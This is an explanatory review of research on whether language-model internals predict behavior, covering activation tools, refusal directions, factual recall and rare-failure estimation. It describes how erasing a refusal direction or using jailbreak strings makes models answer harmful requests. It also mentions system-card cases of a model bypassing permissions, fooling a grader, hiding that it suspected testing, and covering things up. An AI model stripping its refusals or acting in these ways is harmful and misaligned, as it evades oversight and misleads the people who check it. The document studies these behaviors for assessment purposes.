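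In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, was explaining code that contained the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. With "upper" and "lower" it appeared in 57%, which fits the idea that names suggesting limits cause the mistake.

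Based on that idea, many people would also expect a comment explaining what the parameters really do to fix the problem. The agent added one, and the error rate fell only to 73%. A correct explanation of the cause can therefore be a poor guide to which remedy will work.

Karvonen and colleagues score predictors only on measured outcomes, not against the written explanations, because many of those are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less, and they exclude everything in between so that sampling noise doesn't decide the label. The false claims are not obviously false, because each is a hypothesis that the agent thought worth testing.

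They also removed claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once, or effects that failed to reproduce. This reduced the claims for Gemma from 4,433 to 1,294 and left 1,497 for their second model, Qwen3-8B.

### The result: no uplift

A predictor agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, received a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In every condition except the baseline, it could also make up to five calls to one tool that reads the target model's activations. One such tool was an activation oracle, which answered the agent's questions. The others returned either NLA descriptions or the 15 most active SAE features at each of up to 32 token positions the agent chose per call. Karvonen and colleagues didn't allow steering or prompt edits, because an agent with those could more or less run the experiment it was supposed to predict.

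They repeated the Gemma test with predictors from OpenAI and Google, partly to check that Claude had no special advantage on data that another Claude model had helped create. These are the AUROC scores from Karvonen and colleagues:

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
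| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No predictor did better with a tool than with the transcript alone. Most of the differences were small enough to be noise, but the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result for Qwen3-8B was the same.

The team tried fairly hard to overturn the result. When they varied the number of tool calls from 2 to 10 and the number of positions per call from 16 to 64, the uplift stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, with every confidence interval including zero. Giving the agent the NLA description of every token in short transcripts didn't help. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night rewriting the prompts and settings for each tool, and they restored the claims they had filtered out. Finally, they tested Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched on. The transcript alone reached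 0.87, and the tools again added nothing.

### Why the tools didn't help

The predictors did use the tools. Depending on the tool, Opus 4.8 changed its yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims, but these changes introduced about as many errors as they corrected.

Each claim in this test is that some feature of the prompt causes a behavior. The tool outputs nearly always mentioned the feature and the behavior, which were usually visible in the transcript anyway, but almost never connected them. Of the 479 claims where the edit mattered, Karvonen and colleagues found only three for which the NLA descriptions requested by the agent contained an explicit causal statement. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

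When the agent found no mention of a cause in the NLA descriptions, it tended to conclude that the prompt edit would have no effect, and sometimes it was right. In one case, Gemma was asked to recommend a small model for a chatbot and suggested MiniLM, which can't generate text. The agent evaluated the claim that the recommendation would change if the prompt said the chatbot had to respond in natural language. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that write text from models that only encode it, so the agent lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.25. The recommendation did not change when the prompt was edited.

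The same inference failed on a request for a script based on a tabloid headline, in which a television star "gave the crew more than expected". Gemma wrote about the star's secret charity work, but no longer did so when "crew" was replaced with "fans". The NLA description of "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the agent predicted that the swap wouldn't matter. Across the Gemma test, NLA access raised the agent's accuracy from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and lowered it from 73% to 63% on edits that did.

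These tools had looked better in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide a secret or a flaw. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves conspicuous traces in the model. An investigator can flag any concept that is active but doesn't appear in the prompt. In ordinary behavior, the cause is usually a phrase in the prompt, so the concept it activates doesn't stand out.

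The null result has several possible explanations. Activations may not contain the causal relationship, in which case researchers would need to study the model's weights or circuits. Activations may contain it in a form that current tools don't detect. Some of the claims may also be impossible to predict without running the edit, so nobody knows how high a perfect tool would score.

### Does the result apply to system cards?

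In a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, also titled *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what their result means for the company's system cards and call the evaluation a proxy. Anyone able to sample from the model could get the right answers by running the edits, so a tool that did well on the evaluation would save little. System-card investigators examine a model's internals when they have no such check, for example to find out whether the model suspected it was being tested without saying so.

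They give several reasons why the tools might do better there. Most CHIVE behaviors were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, and a model writing code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly. Investigators also tend to follow up unusually specific or surprising tool outputs, which may be more informative than average. Finally, many system-card claims concern what the model believed, such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Investigators could establish a claim like this without predicting the effect of any edit.

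Karvonen and colleagues point out that the argument about beliefs has limits. The claim about the permissions bypass is reassuring because it suggests that the model would not have bypassed permissions if it had thought doing so was illegitimate, which is a counterfactual prediction. Similarly, Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview's overly broad database query was an accident is reassuring only if the model would have written a narrower query had it known what would come back.

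Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence" for now. They note that most system-card case studies don't report what a careful reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so nobody can tell how much the tools added. Developers could fix this with little effort by giving the transcript to a second investigator without access to the tools.

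The study also provides no evidence about rare behavior. Its pipeline excluded anything that happened in fewer than 30% of responses, because estimating small changes in a low rate would have taken many more samples.

### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues did get a better predictor from the CHIVE data, but with a different method. They took tens of thousands of claims about a model's behavior and trained the same model to answer yes or no to each. They tried this on Qwen3-8B and on the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which had produced its training data by investigating its own behavior. Both models improved substantially on new claims, including some from adversarial conversations unlike the training data, and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

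Some of this carried over to a task that neither model had trained on. Users described a dispute, gave their own opinion on who was at fault, and asked the model for its verdict. The researchers then asked the model whether it would have answered differently without the user's opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterward, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. The larger model went from never answering yes to answering yes in 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

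To test whether the models had learned to inspect themselves, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen, then did the same with data about Llama. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. An earlier study with the same two models found that they predicted themselves better on a narrower task, and Karvonen and colleagues can't explain the difference. If the new result holds, the trained models had learned general regularities in how a model responds to edits, which another model could learn just as well. That gives assessors a useful way to make predictions and a stronger baseline for judging interpretability tools.

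### Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

Better evidence that a model's internals can predict its behavior comes from tasks whose mechanism researchers already understand. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct had correctly answered questions in formats that weren't used to build the predictor.

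In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A correct algorithm compares the price with each bound and combines the results. Huang and colleagues looked for the part of the activations that carries one of these intermediate results. They ran the model on two prompts and transplanted that part from one run into the other:

*r′ = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source*

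Here *r_base* and *r_source* are the activations from the two runs. *QᵀQ* picks out the part that carries the intermediate result, and *I − QᵀQ* keeps everything else. Training adjusts *Q* until the model's answer after the transplant matches the algorithm's.

Researchers used a method called counterfactual simulation to predict whether a model had answered a new question correctly. They copied the same part of its activations on that question into several runs that the model was known to have answered correctly. If the resulting answers were consistently what the algorithm the model was thought to use required, they predicted that the model had also answered the new question correctly.

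On prices in dollars, an ordinary probe at the last token of the prompt predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. When the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.856. The model's confidence in its output scored 0.631. Across ten such changes to five tasks, counterfactual simulation did best on eight, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. An assessor who tested only on familiar inputs would therefore have chosen the probe, even though it predicted less well once the inputs changed.

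The advantage was smaller where the researchers knew less about the mechanism. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from abstract algebra to international law, they could model only the step of choosing an option. On questions in the familiar format, the model's confidence was slightly more accurate than the prediction based on the mechanism (0.810 against 0.785). Huang and colleagues also found parts of the early layers that passed the intervention test, because changing them strongly affected the answer, but that predicted errors poorly. They think the model computes these intermediate results easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

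An assessor could use the method in place of an answer key but not in place of the test itself, because it needs the model's activations on the new question and several further runs. Huang and colleagues compared it with output confidence and other probes, but not with a capable model reading the question and the answer, which could easily check whether a price lies between two numbers. Each test set also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and a good AUROC on such a set shows that the method ranks answers well, not that it can forecast how often the model will be wrong. Qwen3-0.6B's output scores also ranked conclusions well, even though its answers were wrong half the time.

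### Prediction without explanation

The causal features in Huang and colleagues' work held up better when conditions changed, as Joshi and colleagues would expect. But a feature can predict behavior that it does not cause. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) independently trained hundreds of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the same artificial classification task. The models learned different rules that gave the same answers on the training data but different answers on new kinds of input.

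One task used strings of brackets. The string "())(" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but they don't nest properly. A model that only counts brackets would accept it, and a model that tracks nesting would reject it. If the training data contain no strings of this kind, ordinary test scores can't distinguish the two models.

Li and colleagues looked instead at attention patterns, which show the earlier tokens each position draws information from. Models whose attention followed the nested structure on familiar inputs were likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. The patterns could therefore distinguish models that behaved the same on familiar inputs. The researchers then removed the attention patterns to see whether the rule depended on them. In some cases it did not, and some patterns that predicted the rule appeared to suppress it.

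A plausible explanation is that whatever in training leads a model to learn the nesting rule also tends to produce the attention pattern. Similarly, a barometer helps forecast a storm, though moving its needle doesn't change the weather. If researchers had required the pattern to pass an intervention test, they would have discarded a useful predictor, so a finding does not have to pass every lower step on the ladder of evidence to reach a higher one.

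Researchers disagree about how much a predictor of this sort is worth. Li and colleagues accept a description of a model's structure if it is useful for prediction, whether or not it is faithful to the mechanism. In the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) consider prediction necessary for a science of AI but call a predictor that explains nothing an "opaque success". An assessor has less reason to object to opacity than a scientist does. Scaling laws, which forecast a model's training loss from its size and computing budget, already help developers plan training runs, whether or not anyone can explain why the laws hold.

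Without an explanation, though, it is hard to know when a predictor will stop working. Li and colleagues could measure the relationship because they had hundreds of comparable models, which were small networks trained on simple tasks. The developer of a large commercial model may have only a few models to compare. A correlation that depends on how models were trained can also disappear when the training changes. For example, if a developer trained its next model to show the attention pattern associated with good behavior, the model would probably show the pattern but might not behave well.

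## What has been checked for refusal and factual recall

Interpretability researchers often cite refusal and factual recall as behaviors they understand. For both, they have proposed a mechanism, altered it inside language models and seen the output change. These interventions are weaker evidence than forecasting which unseen requests a model will refuse, or which questions it will get wrong, more accurately than is possible from the text alone.

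### The refusal direction

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and the models usually do so in stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for an internal difference between the requests that get this response and the ones that don't. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

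*r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)*

They did this at every layer and at several token positions, which produced many candidate directions. They then tested the candidates on another 32 instructions of each kind and kept the one that changed refusals most effectively with the fewest side effects.

The researchers tested the chosen direction on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions that had not been used to find the direction. Erasing the direction from the activations reduced refusals and led the models to produce unsafe answers. Adding it increased refusals on 100 harmless instructions. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

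The intervention was also fairly specific to refusal. The altered models scored about as well as before on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic. But they did consistently worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what models refuse.

However, the size of the effect depended on the model and its system prompt. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 7B with the refusal direction removed complied with 79.9% without a system prompt and 22.6% with its default one. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. An assessor who knew that a model had lost its refusal direction would therefore still have had to test it to learn how often it complied.

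Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the direction means. They found it by comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. In Qwen 1.8B, they found some evidence that the direction tracks refusal. A string of characters that stopped the model from refusing also lowered the reading along the direction to the level of harmless requests, although the requests were as harmful as before. They tried only one such string on one model.

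### More than one direction

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several refusal directions in each model, although the earlier paper's title suggests there is only one. They trained each direction so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. These directions controlled refusal about as well as, or better than, the averaged ones, and lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40% less.

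They then searched for whole regions of directions that all have this effect. They called such a region a cone, and defined it by a few basis directions *b* with non-negative weights:

*r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0*

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Larger Qwen 2.5 models appear to have cones of higher dimension, according to the team's project page, *The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs*. Some of the directions were also independent, in that intervening on one did not change how strongly another was present in later layers. Being at right angles did not guarantee this independence.

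These results are compatible with the original interventions, because changing one direction can be enough to change refusal even if changing others would also work. But anyone who uses that direction to gauge refusal could miss a change in behavior, since something else in the model could cause it while the value along that direction stayed the same.

Different directions can also have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals because the model lacks a capability or the request is unclear. Each category had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were closer to each other than to the rest. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing harmless requests. The categories shared a core of SAE features, and the features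 specific to each category mostly affected the style of the refusal.

The effect of steering also varies between model families. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) steered models with two refusal directions, one for questions the model can't answer and one for requests it shouldn't fulfill. Adding either direction increased refusals by a large amount in Llama models, a moderate amount in Qwen and a smaller amount in Gemma. The method was the same for all three families, so the effect measured in one would have been a poor estimate of the effect in another.

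### Harmfulness and refusal come apart

If the averaged direction might represent harm, a natural check is to look at requests where harm and refusal disagree. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, did this for two Llama models and a Qwen model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They collected harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, and measured which typical group the activations resembled:

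*s = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, accepted harmless)*

Here *cos* is the cosine similarity between an activation and the average for a group, so a positive score means the activation looks more like a refused harmful request. The score depended on the activation's position in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests that the model later accepted still resembled the harmful group. A few tokens later, after the markers that end the user's turn, the same requests resembled the accepted group. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern.

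Zhao and colleagues also ran a causal test. They took harmless instructions such as "how to kill the lights in my room?" and added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model normally answers "no". Steering along the harmfulness direction, taken from the end of the instruction, changed the answer to "yes", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "no". Because "no" was both the correct answer and the refusing one, the test could distinguish a model that classified the request as harmful from one that merely tended to refuse.

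A harmfulness reading therefore does not reliably predict refusal in the cases that matter most. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remains. A probe on the harmfulness signal would correctly flag such a request, but an assessor who therefore expected a refusal would be wrong. The flag may still be useful for filtering incoming requests, and the next section discusses whether it works against attackers who know about it.

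### Refusal in reasoning models

Older chat models had to start refusing or complying with the first word of the reply, so researchers knew where to look for the decision. A reasoning model first writes out its working, called a chain of thought, which can run to many sentences. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested whether the decision in these models happens during the chain of thought.

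One experiment gave 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts to four open reasoning models. Each model generated five chains of thought per prompt and five final answers per chain. An automated grader scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If a prompt had two chains, one always leading to refusal and the other always to compliance, its scores would have a standard deviation of 0.5 overall and 0 within each chain. Fixing the chain substantially reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the remaining standard deviation averaged 0.003, so the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused.

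For prompts of this kind, activations at the end of the prompt can give at most a probability of refusal, because the model has not yet written the text that will decide the outcome. Models also differ in when the outcome is decided. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts whose outcome depended on the chain of thought, then regenerated the rest of the response from successive points along it. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the output of a larger one, the first sentence often decided the outcome. On a request about identity theft, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was decided gradually.

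The same opening sentences had broadly similar effects on a second model, which DeepSeek had trained on output from the same source. This amounts to a successful counterfactual prediction about one model, made from tests on another without examining any activations.

Erasing a refusal direction still made all four reasoning models comply more often, but less reliably than in chat models. It also typically reduced their scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, offer a partial explanation from experiments on the DeepSeek Llama model:

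| What happened to the chain of thought | Refusals reversed by steering |
|---|---|
| The original chain stayed in place | 39% |
| The researchers removed it | 70% |
| The model wrote a new one while steered | 94% |

The original chain of thought evidently reinforced the refusal. When Yang and colleagues kept the new chain but switched off the steering, the text alone produced 48% of the effect. These experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model, and Yamaguchi and colleagues warn that findings from models trained to imitate other models may not transfer to those trained differently.

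### Forecasting refusals

None of these interventions shows how well findings about a model's internals predict refusals, and predictors that don't use activations have become hard to beat. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) trained a text classifier on 10,000 questions and ChatGPT's responses to them. The classifier predicted whether ChatGPT would refuse a new question based on the question's wording, and it was right 75.9% of the time.

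Asking the model whether it will refuse works better. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026), models predicted whether they would refuse a request, then received the request in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 405B 80.0%. On the 85% of requests where Sonnet 4.5 was most confident, its accuracy was 98.3%. Asking for a prediction takes about as much compute as making the request, so this method saves little testing, but its accuracy is a high standard for a probe to meet.

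All the models Gondil tested were much worse at telling refusals from compliance for requests near the boundary of what the models allow, and requests about weapons were consistently the hardest. An assessor would learn most from a probe that helped with those requests.

Tests that compare a safety-refusal probe with such a predictor are hard to find. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness reading matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. But both were detecting harmful requests, and the models' refusals could differ from those classifications. The evidence on safety refusals therefore goes as far as intervention experiments, mainly on open chat models and short requests.

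The evidence goes further for a different kind of refusal, where a model says it doesn't know the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters on 784 factual questions, many of them about events after the models' training data ended. A probe on activations from just before the first word of the reply predicted whether the model would say it didn't know or give a wrong answer. Kazei compared the probe with four predictors that used features of the question, such as its words, length, subject and expected difficulty.

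The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points more accurate on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B the gain was 2.2 points, which is within the noise, although a similar probe gained 18 to 25 points on two other sets of questions. These gains are on unseen questions, but they are over weak baselines, and a capable model reading the same questions might have matched the probe. The predictions also leave out the questions that the model answered correctly, and an assessor wouldn't know in advance which those were.

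Kazei also steered the models. Pushing Qwen's activations along the refusal direction made every reply begin like a refusal, but only about a third continued as one, and the rest gave an answer. Writing the opening words of a refusal into the reply, without changing the activations, produced the same one-in-three rate. Checking only the first word would have greatly overestimated what the direction controls.

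### Where a model stores a fact

For factual recall, much of the work starts from causal tracing, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researcher runs it three times:

1. In the clean run, the researcher records all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
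3. In the restored run, the noise is the same, but the researcher copies in one activation from the clean run.

The effect of that activation is the probability it recovers:

*effect = P(Seattle | restored) − P(Seattle | corrupted)*

Repeating the last run for every layer and token shows where restoring information brings back the answer. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Meng and colleagues found a strong effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Needle". The effect came mainly from the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. They proposed that these blocks look up facts about the subject. To test this, they changed the weights of one such block and got the model to give a new answer, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, even when they rephrased the question.

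In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested many facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and found almost no relationship between a layer's causal tracing effect and how well editing that layer changed the fact. Earlier successful edits had seemed to confirm that tracing shows where a model stores a fact. If it does, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effect. Instead, some layers were good places to edit whether or not tracing pointed to them, so knowing which layer was edited predicted success far better than the tracing result did. Tracing was still of little use under several other definitions of editing, including erasing a fact and strengthening one.

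The two experiments intervene in different ways, which helps explain the mismatch. Tracing finds activations that are enough to restore the answer after researchers damage the input. Editing changes weights in an undamaged model, where each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read, so a change in one place can override information from another. Both methods reach the intervention rung, but the tracing results naturally suggested where to make an edit, and that prediction failed when tested.

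### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Some prompts require a model to combine two facts. Anthropic examined one in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a collection of case studies of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital.

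Anthropic's attribution graph contained both a two-step route from "Dallas" to "Austin" and a weaker, direct one. In the two-step route, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, while "capital" activated features that prompt the model to name a capital. Together these activated features for saying "Austin".

An attribution graph describes a substitute for part of the model, so the researchers tested the two-step route in the model itself. When they suppressed the Texas features, the model stopped answering "Austin". When they replaced those features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Georgia features produced "Atlanta". These results are good evidence for the two-step route, because the researchers could predict each new answer from the hypothesis in advance, and a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced it.

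They don't help much with forecasting, however. The corresponding change to the input replaces "Dallas" with "Oakland", and anyone who knows American geography can predict the result without a graph. A harder test would be to use the strength of the two routes to predict which questions of this form the model gets wrong. If the Texas step is weak for an obscure town, for example, the model might fail on the combined question even though it can answer each half separately.

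The Dallas example isn't typical either. The researchers write that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful studies capture only a small part of what the model does. They chose which cases to publish, as is normal for case studies. An assessor can't assume that the method will work on a new prompt.

### Familiar names and invented answers

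*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined how a model tells whether it knows enough to answer. Using sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 models, the study found some features that were active for well-known people, films, cities and songs, and others that were active for names the model did not recognize. Activating the unknown-name features made the chat model decline questions about familiar subjects, while activating the known-name features made it invent facts about subjects that did not exist.

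Anthropic found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features associated with being unable to answer were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. The model said basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but said it didn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers forced the familiar-name features on, it named a sport for Batkin too.

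Some hallucinations (confident false statements) may therefore arise when a model recognizes a name well enough to stop declining to answer, yet cannot recall the particular fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. This explanation implies a testable prediction that errors should be most common for people who are familiar to the model but about whom it has learned little. Anthropic presented the Karpathy answer as a single case and did not measure how many such errors the features could predict.

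Familiar-name features would probably also miss many hallucinations. Chi and colleagues (2025) found that when a model hallucinates by retrieving the wrong fact about a subject, its internal states look the same as when it answers correctly (cited in Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026, *Masked by Consensus*). A familiar-name feature would be active in both cases.

### Forecasting factual errors

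Ashuach and colleagues tested whether a model's internals help predict its errors. They gave questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained probes on the activations at the end of each question. One probe used the model's own activations to predict whether its answer would be right. Another made the same prediction from the activations of a different model that had read the same question. The second probe shows how well a capable reader of the question could predict whether the answer would be right without access to the target model's internals.

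Across three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, a model's own activations did not reliably predict its errors better than another model's activations did. Gemma was the exception on factual questions, but its activations were also the best at predicting the other models' errors, so they may contain more information about which questions are hard. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so one model's results are a reasonable guide to another's.

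Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where the target model and the other model had different outcomes. On factual questions, the target's own activations now did better in every comparison, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. The advantage appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew in later ones, which is consistent with it coming from the model's attempt to retrieve the fact. There was no advantage on mathematics questions.

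So activations contain some information about a model's factual errors that an outside reader lacks, but an assessor would have trouble using it. Finding the questions on which two models disagree requires running the test itself, with both models answering and someone grading the answers.

Kazei found a larger advantage for Llama 3.2 3B. On two standard sets of trivia questions, a probe predicted correct answers 21 to 25 percentage points better than the best predictor based on word counts and similar features of the question, and it kept most of its accuracy when moved from one set of questions to another. For Qwen3-1.7B on the main set, the gain was 2.4 points, which is within the noise. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, which may have made its activations more informative. But Ashuach and colleagues found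 no overall advantage from probing a larger Llama model when the competing predictor was another language model, so some of the 21 to 25 points may reflect a weak baseline.

Under the definition in *Inside-Out* (2025), a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts only if a score based on its internals ranks the answers better, by a clear margin, than every score based on its output probabilities. This requirement would have ruled out much of the apparent gain in Villuri and colleagues' logic experiment.

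Researchers have tested explanations of factual recall by intervening on the internals of several models, from GPT-2 XL to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They have also forecast errors on unseen questions, but these forecasts rank individual answers and don't establish how often a model will be wrong on a new kind of question. The forecasts are little or no better than good predictions based on the question alone. Huang and colleagues got better results on tasks where they knew the algorithm the model used.

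### What makes these behaviors easy to check

Researchers could find these limits because refusal and factual recall are unusually easy to test. A chat model without a chain of thought usually shows whether it is refusing in its first few words, and the answer to a factual question may be one word, so there are only a few places to read the activations. Testing is somewhat harder in reasoning models, and the refusal direction was less dependable there.

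Both behaviors are also common, so a small sample is enough to measure their rates. If a model refuses half of a set of borderline requests, a random sample of 400 gives the rate to within about 5 percentage points. The same sample would be almost useless for measuring a behavior as rare as the cover-ups in Anthropic's monitoring.

Labels are also easy to produce. Software can find most refusals by searching for common phrases, and factual questions come with answer keys. Both methods can produce wrong labels. Arditi and colleagues used a second model to check whether replies were harmful, since a reply can contain no stock refusal phrase and still be useless. Nobody had independently verified the official answers to 400 of Kazei's questions. But mistakes like these are easy to find by reading a sample, whereas graders may disagree about whether a model was deceptive even after reading the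 whole transcript.

Finally, researchers can construct pairs of inputs that differ in little except the property of interest. Changing Dallas to Oakland changes the state but not the rest of the question, so a difference in the activations is probably related to the state. The match is looser in the refusal work by Arditi and colleagues, who drew harmful and harmless instructions from different collections that also differ in topic and phrasing. Requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as the one about killing the lights, allow a closer comparison, and they helped Zhao and colleagues separate harmfulness from refusal.

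## Rare failures and adversarial inputs

When a failure is rare, a few hundred test prompts will most likely not trigger it, and the tester has to work out how much evidence that result provides.

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

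*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

A model that shows no failures in 3,000 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as one in 1,000, or 10,000 failures in ten million uses. A tester would need about three million sessions without a cover-up, all graded correctly, to show by sampling alone that a new model's cover-up rate was below the one-in-a-million rate from Anthropic's monitoring.

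Chance also affects the answer to a single request, because software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, an automated judge found harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the judge found at least one harmful answer for 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%.

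### What internals could add

A pass-or-fail test doesn't show how close a model came to failing. An engineer with daily water levels, rather than just a record of past floods, can estimate the chance of a flood that has never happened. A model's internals might provide a similar measurement, because the final activation determines a score for every possible next token. Even if the forbidden token has never had the highest score, a researcher can see how far below the highest it was.

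Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model's output will have some property when that happens too rarely for random sampling to detect. Their inputs came from eight artificial sources, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random Spanish tokens. The rare event was that one chosen token became the model's top prediction. They measured its true probability, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, on more than four billion random inputs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model to estimate that probability.

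One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that cause the event. It draws inputs from a distribution *q* that makes the event more likely than the original distribution *p* does, and corrects for this by weighting each hit:

*P(event) = average over q of [p(x)/q(x)] · [1 if x causes the event, otherwise 0]*

If the search made an input 1,000 times more likely, a hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. Wu and Hilton guided the search with gradients, which estimate how changing each input token would change the target's score.

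The other approach, activation extrapolation, keeps the original inputs and studies the activations they produce. Wu and Hilton's better version splits each final activation into a part along a direction that favors the target token and a remainder. It assumes the two parts vary independently and pairs every first part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 recorded activations into more than four billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target token.

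Importance sampling performed best on all three models, which were tiny transformers with one, two and four layers. Activation extrapolation came second, and both methods did better than ordinary sampling. Importance sampling needs the model's weights to compute gradients, but it works by finding real inputs that cause the output, so it resembles a targeted test more than a prediction from the model's internals. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because the search for such inputs can fail. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gave a particular output, but treating the output as random would still give a good estimate of that output's probability.

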